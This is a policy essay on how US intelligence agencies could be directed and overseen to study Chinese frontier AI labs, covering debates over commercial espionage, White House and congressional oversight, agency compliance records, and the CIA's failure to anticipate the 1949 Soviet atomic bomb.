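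The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning expressed serious concern and said that stealing other countries' commercial secrets undermines fair competition and disrupts the global economic and trade order, according to Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026). She was responding to the Post's story, so her remarks don't confirm it.

The commerce ministry's reaction to Ellis in September may matter more to collectors. In Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), a ministry spokesperson threatened severe punishment under laws including the Counter-Espionage Law. The following month, the ministry published draft rules to protect companies' trade secrets from foreigners. A Chinese lab that takes these warnings seriously will watch its staff and networks more closely, which will make it harder for the CIA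 to learn anything there, including what policymakers need.

### Cohen's argument for dropping the ban

Cohen, who was the CIA's deputy director under Obama and Biden, accepts that the ban once made sense. At the time, the government stayed out of private markets, most security-relevant technology came from government programmes, and the United States led in so many fields that it had more to lose than to gain from legitimising commercial spying. He thinks these reasons no longer apply. Private companies now produce the important advances in AI, chips and quantum science, and China is catching up or has caught up in many fields. He also points to Chinese theft, citing a CSIS count of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology.

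Cohen therefore wants the government to formally lift the ban and give foreign companies' secrets to American firms that work on frontier technologies. According to a South China Morning Post report relayed in 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), he would have the agencies spy for this purpose only on adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and share the results only in designated fields. He also asks for strict rules and oversight to preserve competition and to stop anyone from using the secrets for partisan or personal ends.

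The case recently gained attention because of an alleged Chinese intelligence operation that targeted Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang has denied sharing company secrets. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) warns that a sweeping response could hurt American chip companies more than Chinese ones. On 6 December, in *Former CIA Deputy Director on acting against state-sponsored economic espionage*, Rascoe (2026) asked Cohen whether the scandal made his proposal more urgent. The scandal is certainly a reason to protect American companies better, but it is a weaker reason to steal from Chinese ones, because that wouldn't make Nvidia any safer.

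Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told the South China Morning Post that Cohen was wrong on several points. Chase argued that a government with valuable secrets to hand out invites corruption, and that choosing the recipients could get messy. He also worried about patents and other protections for inventions, which require companies to trust governments with their technical information. Inventors might hesitate to apply for patents in a country whose government was known for stealing technology and giving it to their competitors.

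Choosing recipients is already a problem in AI. The five developers in the Post's account compete with one another and with smaller American companies. If the CIA told all five about a cheaper way to train models, a start-up that wasn't told would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of its work. Briefing every American developer would be fairer, but a secret shared with hundreds of recipients would probably leak and could expose its source. Even a single company could expose a source by suddenly abandoning a line of research that a Chinese lab had privately found to be a dead end.

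Cohen's strongest point is that American restraint hasn't stopped China. In 2015 President Xi agreed with Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain, and US officials later accused China of breaking the promise. So it makes little sense to keep the ban in the hope that China will reciprocate. But his argument applies less well to frontier AI than to fields such as batteries, where Chinese companies lead. In CAISI's 2026 tests, the best Chinese models were six to eight months behind, so American labs would often be accepting risk and lost trust in exchange for methods they already had or could read in DeepSeek's papers. The exceptions would be ways of getting more out of fewer chips, which Chinese labs have had good reason to develop.

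### How company readers could change what the CIA collects

Even if the briefings are legal and fair, they could change which questions the CIA tries to answer. A case officer who has an hour with a DeepSeek engineer can't ask everything. An American lab would want to know which training methods had failed, so that it could avoid running the same experiments, and the price and release date of DeepSeek's next model, so that it could time its own launch. A Commerce official would want to know whose chips DeepSeek had used in those experiments, and a bank regulator would want to know whether the next model could break into a bank's computer systems.

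Some intelligence, such as an early, accurate account of an unreleased model's abilities, would help American companies plan and help the White House judge the danger. But companies have little commercial reason to ask whether Chinese labs could be trusted to keep a safety agreement, or how those labs would behave if one of their systems escaped control.

AI companies would also be unusually attentive readers. Their engineers could tell the CIA within a day that a report was useful and which question to ask next, while the Commerce Department might take weeks to comment or never do so. Managers who measured success by readers' reactions would gradually move collectors towards the companies' questions without ever deciding to put them first. Officers who hoped to work for an AI company would have another reason to keep it happy.

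Stanley Kober raised a similar worry in *Why spy?*, arguing that the Clinton administration had diverted the agencies to economic espionage when they should have been devoting their resources to serious threats such as terrorism. The risk is easier to miss with AI, because CIA officers' reports for OpenAI and for the White House could both count as intelligence on Chinese frontier labs. An increase in such reports would look like progress on the president's order even if the extra ones answered only the companies' questions.

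The CIA could still gain from talking to the companies, whose engineers could check a source's account of a training run. To limit the companies' influence on what it collects, the agency could let them comment on reports it has already written for policymakers but not submit their own collection requirements. It could also record which reports it prepared mainly for companies, so that nobody counts them as answers to the government's questions.

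## How the White House and Congress check that an order is carried out

A record of whom the CIA writes its reports for will help only if someone with authority over the agency reads it. In September 2025 Santi Ruiz, who runs the interview series Statecraft, asked Dean Ball how the White House would get the intelligence agencies to carry out the AI Action Plan's recommendation on foreign frontier AI. Ball, the plan's main drafter, had left the White House science office a few weeks earlier. Ruiz pointed out that the agencies are notoriously hard to coordinate and that the science office was much smaller than under President Biden.

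Ball ranked the item among the plan's hardest and said his technical knowledge of AI wouldn't have helped him much in getting an intelligence agency to act. He thought the job needed people the agencies already trusted. When an agency stalls, he said, these people should find out what is in the way and try to settle it with the agency. If that fails, they need "top cover", meaning a call to the White House chief of staff. Ball expected this to work as long as enough people in the White House kept caring about the item.

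Ruiz replied that a senior official can't easily "ride herd on the intelligence community" and read progress reports every two weeks, so the work takes a whole staff. Ball agreed that the science office would have to hire. Ball had also said that the chief of staff can't think more than about ten days ahead. So the chief of staff's backing can help get an overdue paper out of an agency, but it is less useful for a project that takes years. The CIA's effort to recruit a source at a Chinese lab could stall a dozen times without any one delay being serious enough to take to the chief of staff.

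Ball had tried to win the agencies' agreement before the plan came out. By late April 2025 the text was about three quarters finished, and he spent the next two and a half months negotiating it. To keep the whole government from commenting on every page or leaking it, he sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, along with any others under the same goal. He ran between 20 and 40 of these negotiations at once. He used AI to simulate agencies' objections to prepare for them, and he visited agencies in person. He said that no agency's leaders were surprised by the plan's recommendations for them.

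This was a good way to get a plan published quickly. But an agency that clears a sentence agrees only that it may appear, which is easy to agree to when the document, as Ball put it, contains no "shalls". Ball had also worked least with the intelligence agencies. When the plan came out, Jenny Marron of IAPS noticed that the three executive orders issued with it dealt only with promoting American AI. She asked what would make agencies act on the security recommendations while their budgets and staff were shrinking, and how they should choose what to give up. NSPM-11 turned the intelligence item into an order the following June, but nobody has publicly answered her second question.

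### Why the White House knows less than the agencies

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent, who usually knows more about how difficult the work is and how much effort has gone into it. If the CIA reported after a year that it had no source inside Moonshot, the White House couldn't easily tell whether case officers had tried and failed or had hardly tried.

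A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a manager cares only about her own convenience. Doing the work costs her *c*, neglecting it costs her *F* if someone finds out, and the chance of that is *p*. She does the work if

*p* × *F* > *c*.

Suppose moving ten linguists to Chinese AI would cause an official 10 units of trouble, and a reprimand for not moving them would cause her 50. She would move them only if the chance *p* that her inaction is discovered were above 20%. Most officials also follow orders because they think they should, so the real threshold is lower. Under this model, a more strongly worded order may still change little, because it raises only the penalty *F*, and even a large *F* hardly matters if *p* is close to zero.

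Secrecy keeps *p* low. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways of overseeing an agency: inspecting its work routinely ("police patrols") and relying on complaints from people it has let down ("fire alarms"). Fire alarms take less effort. They work fairly well for a department that inspects aircraft, because airlines and passengers notice when the inspections stop. But hardly anyone outside the government can complain that a secret study of DeepSeek is missing. The release of DeepSeek's R1 did set off an alarm in Washington, but by then it was too late for the study to be useful.

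Secrecy can also keep out the people who would do the checking. Ball said officials sometimes classify a discussion between agencies to limit who can take part. A White House aide who understands how labs train models can't question a report from a source she isn't allowed to know about. Ball also described receiving memos that gave him two hours to approve a recommendation, with none of the background. An aide in that position has a formal say over the document but is unlikely to notice that the paragraph on foreign labs has become vaguer since the last draft.

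Even an insider can fail to see what has happened to an order. In December 1998 CIA director George Tenet, who then also led the whole intelligence community, declared war on Osama bin Laden in a memo and wrote that he wanted "no resources or people spared". According to Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), a history of the agencies before the 11 September 2001 attacks, the memo had little effect outside the CIA and apparently never reached the FBI.

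### How agencies can comply on paper

Regular reports are the obvious remedy, but the agency being checked writes them. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) describes how agencies responded to a 2019 presidential order to publish plans for regulating AI. The Energy Department posted the official template on its website with "None" in every section. The health department used the same template to list 11 laws that gave it authority over AI, more than 32 collections of information and four planned regulations. Counting published plans would not have distinguished between the two departments.

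An intelligence agency could report every two weeks that it "continues to prioritise" Chinese AI. The White House would learn more by asking which questions about foreign labs the agency had failed to answer since the last report, and who was now working on them. A manager could still give an empty reply, but she would have to make a specific claim that a later reader could find false.

Ball said that agencies carry out the parts of executive orders that have deadlines, which he called forcing functions. But an agency can meet a deadline for a strategy by writing one that commits nobody to anything. Deadlines also pull people away from work that has none. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strongly rewarding workers for tasks that are easy to measure can make them do their other tasks worse. The public text of NSPM-11 sets no deadline for work on foreign AI,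 so a manager with one AI specialist in September 2026 had a good reason to assign her to almost any other task in the memorandum.

Ball thought an event at which the president speaks was even better than a deadline, because nobody wants the president to announce something that isn't ready. He suggested that a planned visit by the president or the defense secretary could speed up construction of a drone test site. A visitor can see whether the site has been built. The nearest equivalent for intelligence might be a briefing before a meeting with China's president. That would certainly get analysts' attention, but good analysts could prepare an impressive briefing in a week from published papers, even if the agencies had collected nothing new.

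Spending is harder to fake than a report, but an agency can relabel what it already spends. If the White House budget office asked how much the NSA spends on foreign frontier AI, the NSA could count a team that monitors Chinese telephone companies, because some of those companies also run data centres. A better test would be to ask which work the agency had stopped to pay for any new team. The science office can't apply this pressure by itself because, according to Ball, it controls no budget.

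The president can also dismiss an agency head who ignores an order, but that is a drastic response to a missing study of chips. More often, the White House makes an agency name someone responsible. In 2024, for example, the Biden administration told agencies across the government to appoint chief AI officers. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that 89% of the 80 officers whom agencies had publicly named already had another main job, such as running the agency's computer systems. An official may do both jobs well, but daily crises in the old job can leave little time for the new one.

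Tenet had less success with a personnel rule in the late 1990s. He declared that intelligence officers must work in another agency before promotion to the senior ranks, but every agency, including his own, ignored the rule. When agencies did fill these temporary posts, they often sent people they could easily spare. One senior official told Zegart he was tempted to advertise that "only stupid people doing unimportant work need apply".

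### How often agencies carry out such instructions

Zegart spent two years finding out what happened to proposals for reforming US intelligence between 1991 and 2001. She collected 12 unclassified studies by commissions, think tanks and government bodies. They made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence. She checked whether each had led to any change before the attacks of September 2001, and most had not. Agencies carried out only a few in full, and several of those only asked for more study. In a blog post, *9/11*, Zegart (2007) went further and said that most of the completed ones were of this kind.

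The studies' recommendations turned out to be sensible, since official investigations after the September 11 attacks identified the same main weaknesses, including poor information sharing and unclear priorities. Fifty-six of the recommendations were about setting priorities. By September 2001 the NSA had more than 1,500 formal priorities, and intelligence officials told congressional investigators that the system was "so broad as to be meaningless".

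Still, these were proposals, mostly from outsiders, and an agency could ignore them without disobeying anyone. Some would have needed a new law. Zegart also acknowledged that some commissions set unrealistic goals, that a government can set up a commission to delay action, and that some of the proposals look short-sighted in retrospect. Her count is therefore better evidence of how slowly intelligence agencies change than of how they respond to a president's order.

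Lawrence, Cui and Ho studied whether agencies carried out instructions with the force of law. They listed every action required by two presidential orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and by the AI in Government Act of 2020. Excluding one requirement whose deadline hadn't passed, they counted 45. In October and November 2022, they searched public documents for evidence that agencies had met these requirements, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague. They could confirm that 27% had been met. For more than half, they couldn't establish what had happened.

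If agencies had done everything in the unknown group, the true rate would be about 84%, so the range of possible rates is very wide. The study is more informative about which kinds of instructions agencies carry out. In the two presidential orders, agencies were more likely to carry out requirements that had a deadline and a specific product. This supports Ball's view, but a report due in 90 days is also easier than an open-ended task, so the deadline may not be the only reason. Agencies also met none of the four deadlines in the act of Congress.

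Vague wording made compliance worse. The budget office issued its instructions for the plans on regulating AI about 16 months late and didn't specify which agencies had to write one. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible White House committee for the list and got no answer. They identified 41 agencies that seemed likely to be covered and found plans from five. NSPM-11 likewise leaves open which intelligence agencies must work on foreign AI.

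Agencies did better with later orders. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* followed the 150 requirements in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had clearer tasks, deadlines and reporting rules than earlier orders. After 180 days, its researchers could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements that were due by then and that the White House said were complete. In late 2024, 86% of 35 large agencies had filed what the Biden administration required, either a plan or a declaration that they didn't use AI. The rate for plans under the 2019 order was 12%. Some of the improvement could come from comparing larger agencies with a more mixed set, but the difference is big enough that White House attention probably mattered.

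The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the count most relevant to foreign labs. It tracked all 103 recommendations in the plan that Ball drafted and found the best results where a department could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something. The Wilson Center doesn't say which group the intelligence recommendation falls into, but it seems most likely to be among the 33 whose status couldn't be verified.

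| Count | What it covered | Confirmed done | Partly done or under way | Not done | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spying Blind* | 340 recommendations on intelligence, 1991–2001 | 35 | 30 | 268 | 7 |
| Lawrence and colleagues | 45 legal requirements on AI, checked in late 2022 | 12 | Not counted separately | 7 | 26 |
| Stanford HAI | 21 requirements due within 90 days of the 2023 order, all complete according to the White House | 11 | 8 | None confirmed | 2 |
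| Wilson Center | 103 Action Plan recommendations, August 2026 | 7 | 63 | None listed | 33 |

(Lawrence and colleagues give their first figure as 11 in one place, but their percentages and total only work with 12.)

The third row shows how much a count of completed requirements can depend on who does the counting. The White House had described all 21 requirements as complete, but outside researchers could confirm only about half. Those researchers could look for the published documents, but no outsider could check in the same way if the DNI told the president that the agencies had prioritised foreign AI.

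### Who in the White House could do the checking

The National Security Council staff would traditionally have followed up an order like NSPM-11. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, reorganised the staff, and more than 100 people were sent on leave, according to press reports at the time. Ball said much of the staff's technology work then passed to the science office by default, and anything vaguely related to AI came to him.

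This gave the science office more influence inside the White House but probably less over the rest of the government. Ball explained that even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist when all the president's top aides want the same thing. Without an active National Security Council, that group of aides is weaker. This matters most for intelligence, because the council's staff deal with the spy agencies every day, while the science office's staff mostly don't.

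Ball estimated that the science office had 25 or 30 people when he left, and former staff had told him it had about 150 under Biden. He expected it to grow but argued that the smaller office had achieved considerably more. He said larger teams spend their time fighting over who is responsible for a subject, as a biosecurity team and a biotechnology team might. His argument is reasonable for drafting policy, which one good writer can do quickly. Checking on agencies is slower and more repetitive, and it is disrupted more when the person doing it leaves, as Ball did a few weeks after the plan appeared.

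Yet the basic check may not need many people. Perhaps five intelligence agencies matter most for foreign AI. An aide who spent half a day with each of them every two weeks would use two and a half of her ten working days. She would need more time whenever she found a problem, and she would need the right clearances, some knowledge of AI and a boss she could reach. A White House with 30 science staff could spare one such person, but it would have to keep her on the job after the president's attention had moved elsewhere.

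The orders of June 2026 gave several White House offices work on AI, but apparently did not tell any of them to check how the DNI carried out the paragraph on foreign AI, since no such task is on Horizon's list. Horizon found that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had a named part in several tasks. Kratsios would help lead a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power, and Rubio would review some documents, including a joint strategy for AI security. The Office of the National Cyber Director had reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order on testing American models, but it had only a few dozen staff, and some who worked on AI had recently left.

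Since October 2026, the White House official best placed to check has been Jay Clayton, who is also the DNI. His second role narrows the information gap because he can demand details that an ordinary White House aide would never see. But he would also be checking his own work, so if the agencies neglected foreign labs, the president would probably hear about it from the official responsible for preventing that.

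### What Congress can do

The intelligence committees can demand a lot of information that the White House's own AI staff might not see, and they don't work for the president. They can question officials in closed hearings, where a witness can't avoid a question just because the answer is secret. But members have to know what to ask. A witness who says that coverage of Chinese AI has "significantly improved" has told the committee very little, and a member who doesn't know the difference between training a model and serving it to customers may not notice. Members also can't call an outside expert during a closed hearing to check an answer.

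Congress can also require written reports, but the missed deadlines under the AI in Government Act show that setting a deadline in law is not enough. Committee staff have to notice when a report is late and read it when it arrives. The public doesn't know whether Congress received the DNI's strategy on emerging technologies, which was due in March 2026.

Congress can apply more pressure through funding, by withholding part of an agency's money until the agency does something. The defence act for 2026 withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited videos of strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could likewise withhold some of ODNI's money until the DNI delivered a first assessment of foreign labs, but this would risk taking money from the already depleted office that has to organise the work. Withholding travel money is a better design,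 because it inconveniences the agency's leader without taking money from the analysts' work.

Authority over the money is also split inside Congress. The intelligence committees write the rules and authorise spending, but the appropriations committees provide the money, and the armed services committees have a say over the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. An agency that dislikes one committee's demand can look for support from another. The 9/11 Commission made unifying congressional oversight one of its five main recommendations.

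The commission also wanted the government to publish each intelligence agency's total budget, arguing that keeping the numbers secret makes it "hard to judge priorities and foster accountability". Congress settled for the total of the national program, which ODNI first published in 2007. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) concluded that this disclosure had built public trust without any significant harm to security that the committee could see. Publishing each agency's total wouldn't reveal spending on foreign AI, but it would show whether the CIA's budget was growing while its leaders promised to do more.

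The same review shows how slowly Congress can act. In 2011 the commission's two chairmen complained that the DNI's role over budgets and staff was "lamentably ambiguous". In May 2026 the terrorism expert Bruce Hoffman told the committee that these concerns had arguably not gone away. Congress wrote the ambiguous law in 2004 and could have amended it in any year since. The committee also warned that presidents differ in whether they rely on the DNI or the CIA director. If President Trump puts his questions about Chinese AI to the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, the CIA may answer them well while the DNI's wider programme makes no progress, and the president would have little reason to notice.

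The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, does detailed checking that members are too busy to do themselves. The Wilson Center cites the GAO's finding that four agencies weren't systematically recording what they learned from buying AI. But the GAO has traditionally had much less access to intelligence agencies than to civilian ones, so the committees depend more on their own small staffs and on the agencies' inspectors general, who usually investigate waste and misconduct. An inspector general could check whether the CIA followed the order on foreign AI if a committee requested it.

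An easier method would be to ask the people who were supposed to receive the intelligence. Ball told Ruiz that it "boggles the mind" how much information could be passing between the intelligence agencies and the export-control bureau but wasn't. A committee could ask the bureau what its five most important questions about Chinese labs were over the past year, and how many of them an agency had answered in time to affect a decision. That would create the fire alarm that secrecy normally prevents. Commerce officials might be reluctant to complain, since they need the agencies' help again next month and work for the same president, but they would find it hard to claim that they had received an answer if they hadn't.

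### The case against close supervision

Ruiz himself raised the most practical objection, which is that requiring a secretary's personal approval can create a backlog. In May 2025 reporters found that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was personally approving every contract above $100,000. More than 200 contracts at the government's weather and ocean agency were waiting for him, some of them for office supplies. Ball agreed that this was a real danger and thought it spread to lower levels. If a secretary insists on seeing everything, a deputy has a reason to insist on seeing it first, so that junior staff don't go straight to the top.

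The same could happen with intelligence if Wiles or Clayton had to approve each new requirement about Moonshot. A collector who intercepted a useful email on Monday might have to wait until Friday for permission to look for the contract it mentioned. The White House can avoid this by checking the work afterwards instead of approving it in advance.

Even checking afterwards takes time from people who have little to spare. If each report to the White House took two days to prepare, an agency that sent one every two weeks would spend 52 working days a year on them. An agency with only two analysts on foreign AI would lose about a tenth of their time. A report every three months would take eight days a year, which seems reasonable for an assurance that the work is happening.

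The danger of political pressure is harder to remove. An aide who meets analysts every two weeks to ask about their progress can also ask why their conclusions aren't stronger. Analysts who remember the dismissals after the 2025 assessment of a Venezuelan gang may give in the first time they are asked. Ball's account of White House hiring adds to this worry. He said the personnel office asks candidates what position they think the president would take on an issue, and tests whether they can argue for it convincingly. This is a sensible way to choose people to carry out a president's policies, but a less sensible way to choose supervisors for analysts, who sometimes have to tell the president what he doesn't want to hear.

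Supervisors could ask only whether an agency has covered a question, when it will answer and what it still doesn't know, without commenting on its conclusions. Agencies could also send each major assessment to the White House and the intelligence committees at the same time, so that any later rewrite would be obvious. But an aide can apply pressure while obeying both rules. If she keeps asking analysts whether they have looked hard enough for smuggled chips, they will have a good idea of what she wants them to find.

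## Reorganisation as a remedy: Soviet atomic intelligence and current proposals

Even perfect supervision would leave the work on foreign AI spread across the same agencies. Reformers therefore often want to reorganise the work, usually by putting one person, committee or new office in charge. The United States tried this after 1945, when it wanted to know how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb.

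### Who watched the Soviet bomb project

During the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also controlled American intelligence on other countries' atomic work. A paper by the National Intelligence Authority (1946), the cabinet-level body that then supervised intelligence, describes his Foreign Intelligence Branch as under his personal direction. CIA's *Coordination of Intelligence Activities Related to Foreign Atomic Energy Developments and Potentialities* lists the branch's staff as three or four officers, two or three scientists and a few stenographers.

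In February 1947 the branch moved to the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA later that year. According to an official CIA history, *The Office of Scientific Intelligence, 1949-68* (Weber, 1972), David Lilienthal, chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, thought the work belonged with him and never accepted the decision. The National Intelligence Authority's *NIA Meeting Minutes* (1947) record that the commission wanted three people to search the branch's files and keep whatever concerned uranium deposits. The CIA later based its estimates largely on how much uranium the Soviet Union had. The atomic group moved twice more, to the CIA's office for secret operations in the spring of 1948 and to a new Office of Scientific Intelligence in January 1949.

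Other agencies meanwhile made their own estimates, which differed widely. In October 1947 the head of the atomic group complained that the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission were withholding information. A month later the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, set up the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee. The CIA chaired it, and the other members came from the State Department, the three armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon's Research and Development Board. It was American intelligence's first interagency committee on a scientific subject.

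The committee didn't end the disputes. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, had asked for a joint judgement of how soon another country could build a bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to the answer in December 1947, but in January two of its officials told Hickenlooper's staff that it was "seriously misleading". Hickenlooper wrote that he was "in a state of confusion" about whether the government had any reliable information.

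### The estimates of 1946 to 1949

Steury (2005) comments in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the analysts' projections became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and warned that such estimates were "at best educated guesswork". By December 1947 they were almost certain that it couldn't come before 1951 and doubted it would come before 1953. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

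The analysts based their estimate on the American timeline. In June 1947 they believed the Soviet Union had, at most, a small experimental reactor like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that reactor started. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which their report called the "absolute lower limit".

Steury, a CIA historian, argues that American experience offered no valid timeline, because Soviet scientists had help from spies and captured Germans and knew that a bomb would work. The dates suggest that the method was better than he allows. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and 31 months from then is late July 1949. The analysts had the interval almost exactly right but counted it from a date five months too late.

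They made a much larger mistake when they moved the most probable date to 1953. They thought that the Soviet Union lacked uranium, because the United States and Britain had bought control of the rich deposits elsewhere, and that restrictions on equipment exports were working. The Soviet Union was in fact short of rich ore. Its ore often contained only 1 or 2% uranium, compared with at least 50% in high-grade ore. But by 1946 it was mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about.

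An analyst today could make the same mistake with chips. If she starts by assuming that a Chinese lab has only the Nvidia chips that export controls allow, she may dismiss good evidence that the lab has trained a larger model than those chips could train.

The CIA had evidence of this kind about uranium. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. Calcium this pure can separate uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal, while the United States made between three and five tons of calcium a year. Only nuclear work required pure calcium in such quantities.

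The June 1947 report concluded that the calcium shipments pointed to two large reactors, but that known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a project of that size. The analysts trusted the reserves figure, which came from prewar geological surveys, and decided that the Soviet programme was going badly. In July a source at the plant provided shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for a uranium factory near Moscow. Later that year the CIA tested samples and confirmed that the calcium was suitable.

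A year later the CIA accepted that its figure for Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could make but left the probable date of the first one at mid-1953, according to Atomic Archive's text of *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

### How the Air Force detected the test

In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, told the Army Air Forces to build a system for detecting foreign atomic tests. According to Weber, the order came with neither priority nor funds. The Pentagon, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the budget office argued about money and control for the next two years. In 1948 the Research and Development Board concluded that a fully working system was impossible before mid-1953, but the Air Force had an interim network running by the spring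 of 1949.

A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive atoms, which the wind can carry for thousands of kilometres. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected dust on paper filters. The radioactivity of the filters set off the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test.

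Other aircraft then collected more samples. The United States warned Britain, which sent planes to sample the air north of Scotland. The US Navy analysed rainwater in Alaska and Washington. Chemists could estimate the age of the material because some radioactive atoms decay faster than others, so their proportions change over time. A laboratory at Los Alamos judged that most of the radioactivity was probably no more than a month old. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and put the explosion between 27 and 29 August. The debris also showed that the bomb had used plutonium.

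Burr (2019) writes that on 9 September Hillenkoetter gave President Truman a report that named an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause. Eleven days later, analysts in another part of the CIA issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb. Burr thinks these analysts had lost touch with the scientific work. Secrecy about the flights may also have kept the news from them. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

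In October Hillenkoetter told Congress that the agencies had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date they had considered possible. Their most probable date was wrong by almost four years.

### Access, organisation and judgement

Part of the failure came from a lack of access, which no committee could have fixed. Congressman Chester Holifield defended the CIA by saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia "like you order groceries". The Soviet interior ministry ran the bomb factories deep inside the country, and Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes the elaborate steps the Soviet Union took to hide its programme. The CIA's atomic analysts had hoped to follow the project through scientific papers, but by March 1948 the agency's field officers reported that no useful scientific information was coming out.

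Poor organisation made things worse. The atomic group changed offices three times in under two years, and other agencies held back information it needed. A January 1947 agreement (Central Intelligence Group, 1947) had made a scientific branch responsible for a national programme of scientific intelligence. Fourteen months later Vannevar Bush, head of the Research and Development Board, which depended on that programme, complained that the CIA had never really begun to meet the board's needs. The CIA's main analytical office wrote roughly 80 national estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Berlin blockade and the risk of a communist election victory in Italy took up much of the office's attention.

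But neither lack of access nor poor organisation explains why analysts discounted the calcium reports. The reports came from a well-placed source, wartime aerial photographs supported them, and they reached the right analysts in time, but those analysts believed the geological evidence instead. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the problem, later blamed hubris. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data may also have distrusted informants. If he is right, hiring machine-learning engineers won't improve an agency's understanding of Chinese labs unless they also learn how to judge human sources.

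Willard Machle, the first head of the Office of Scientific Intelligence, blamed both analysis and collection. A week after Truman's announcement, he complained to Hillenkoetter about "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence", meaning estimates that relied on old geology. He then spent months arguing that his office couldn't do its job without more raw information and that it should have much more say over secret operations. In February 1950, Hillenkoetter sided with the officers who ran those operations, and Machle resigned.

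The two main organisational remedies were already in place when the CIA failed to anticipate the Soviet bomb. The joint committee had existed for almost two years, and the Office of Scientific Intelligence for eight months. In January 1949, a review for the National Security Council, led by the future CIA director Allen Dulles, had recommended the atomic committee as a model for other sciences. Eight months is too short to judge a new office. The committee's record is harder to excuse, because it had issued an estimate every six months and kept the same mistaken assumption about uranium.

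### What the agencies changed after 1949

In November 1949 the committee became the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee. Weber calls this "a change in name only", since the committee's members and duties stayed the same. The agencies made more useful changes to how they worked. From January 1950 the committee sent its estimates to a board of intelligence chiefs for approval before publication. In June a review recommended giving atomic intelligence a higher priority, supporting the detection system, sending technical specialists abroad to help collectors, and dropping a rule requiring unanimous consent. In 1951 the CIA's director appointed a panel of outside consultants, chaired by the power-company executive William Webster, to check the estimates.

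The committee remained the only producer of national estimates on the Soviet atomic programme until 1965. It gave officials one agreed text instead of several conflicting ones. Agencies could also contribute what they knew best without repeating the CIA group's daily research.

Much of the improvement, though, came from better access. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union sent home German scientists who had worked on its bomb, and Weber describes interviews with them as the cornerstone of later analysis. The U-2 spy plane and then satellites gave analysts pictures of the sites. But according to the CIA's overview of the period, the agencies agreed about Soviet missiles in 1959 and disagreed by 1964, partly because they had more data to interpret. The Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August 1953 surprised Washington again, four years after the reforms began.

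A drawback of concentrating the work was that the head of the CIA's atomic division could keep its information from the rest of the agency until he left in 1955. He personally approved clearances for the most sensitive reports, and at times he dealt with the CIA's director without telling his own superiors.

Outside atomic energy, central control lasted less than three years. In October 1949 the intelligence chiefs approved a directive, drafted by Machle's office over the summer, that created a Scientific Intelligence Committee, chaired by the CIA, to coordinate the whole field. The committee set up groups on guided missiles, aircraft, electronics, and chemical and biological weapons. The armed services thought the CIA was taking over military intelligence. According to Weber's second volume, their three members on the committee voted in April 1951 to abolish the groups, and the members from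 the CIA, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission voted to keep them.

The services won in August 1952, when a new directive abolished the committee and divided the subject into "scientific" and "technical" intelligence. The CIA got basic science, civilian medicine and scientific resources, and the Pentagon's agencies got weapons and the applied research behind them. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee survived, but the military agencies now shared responsibility for atomic intelligence. According to the CIA's overview, those agencies had originally accepted the atomic committee because the CIA's atomic group knew the subject well.

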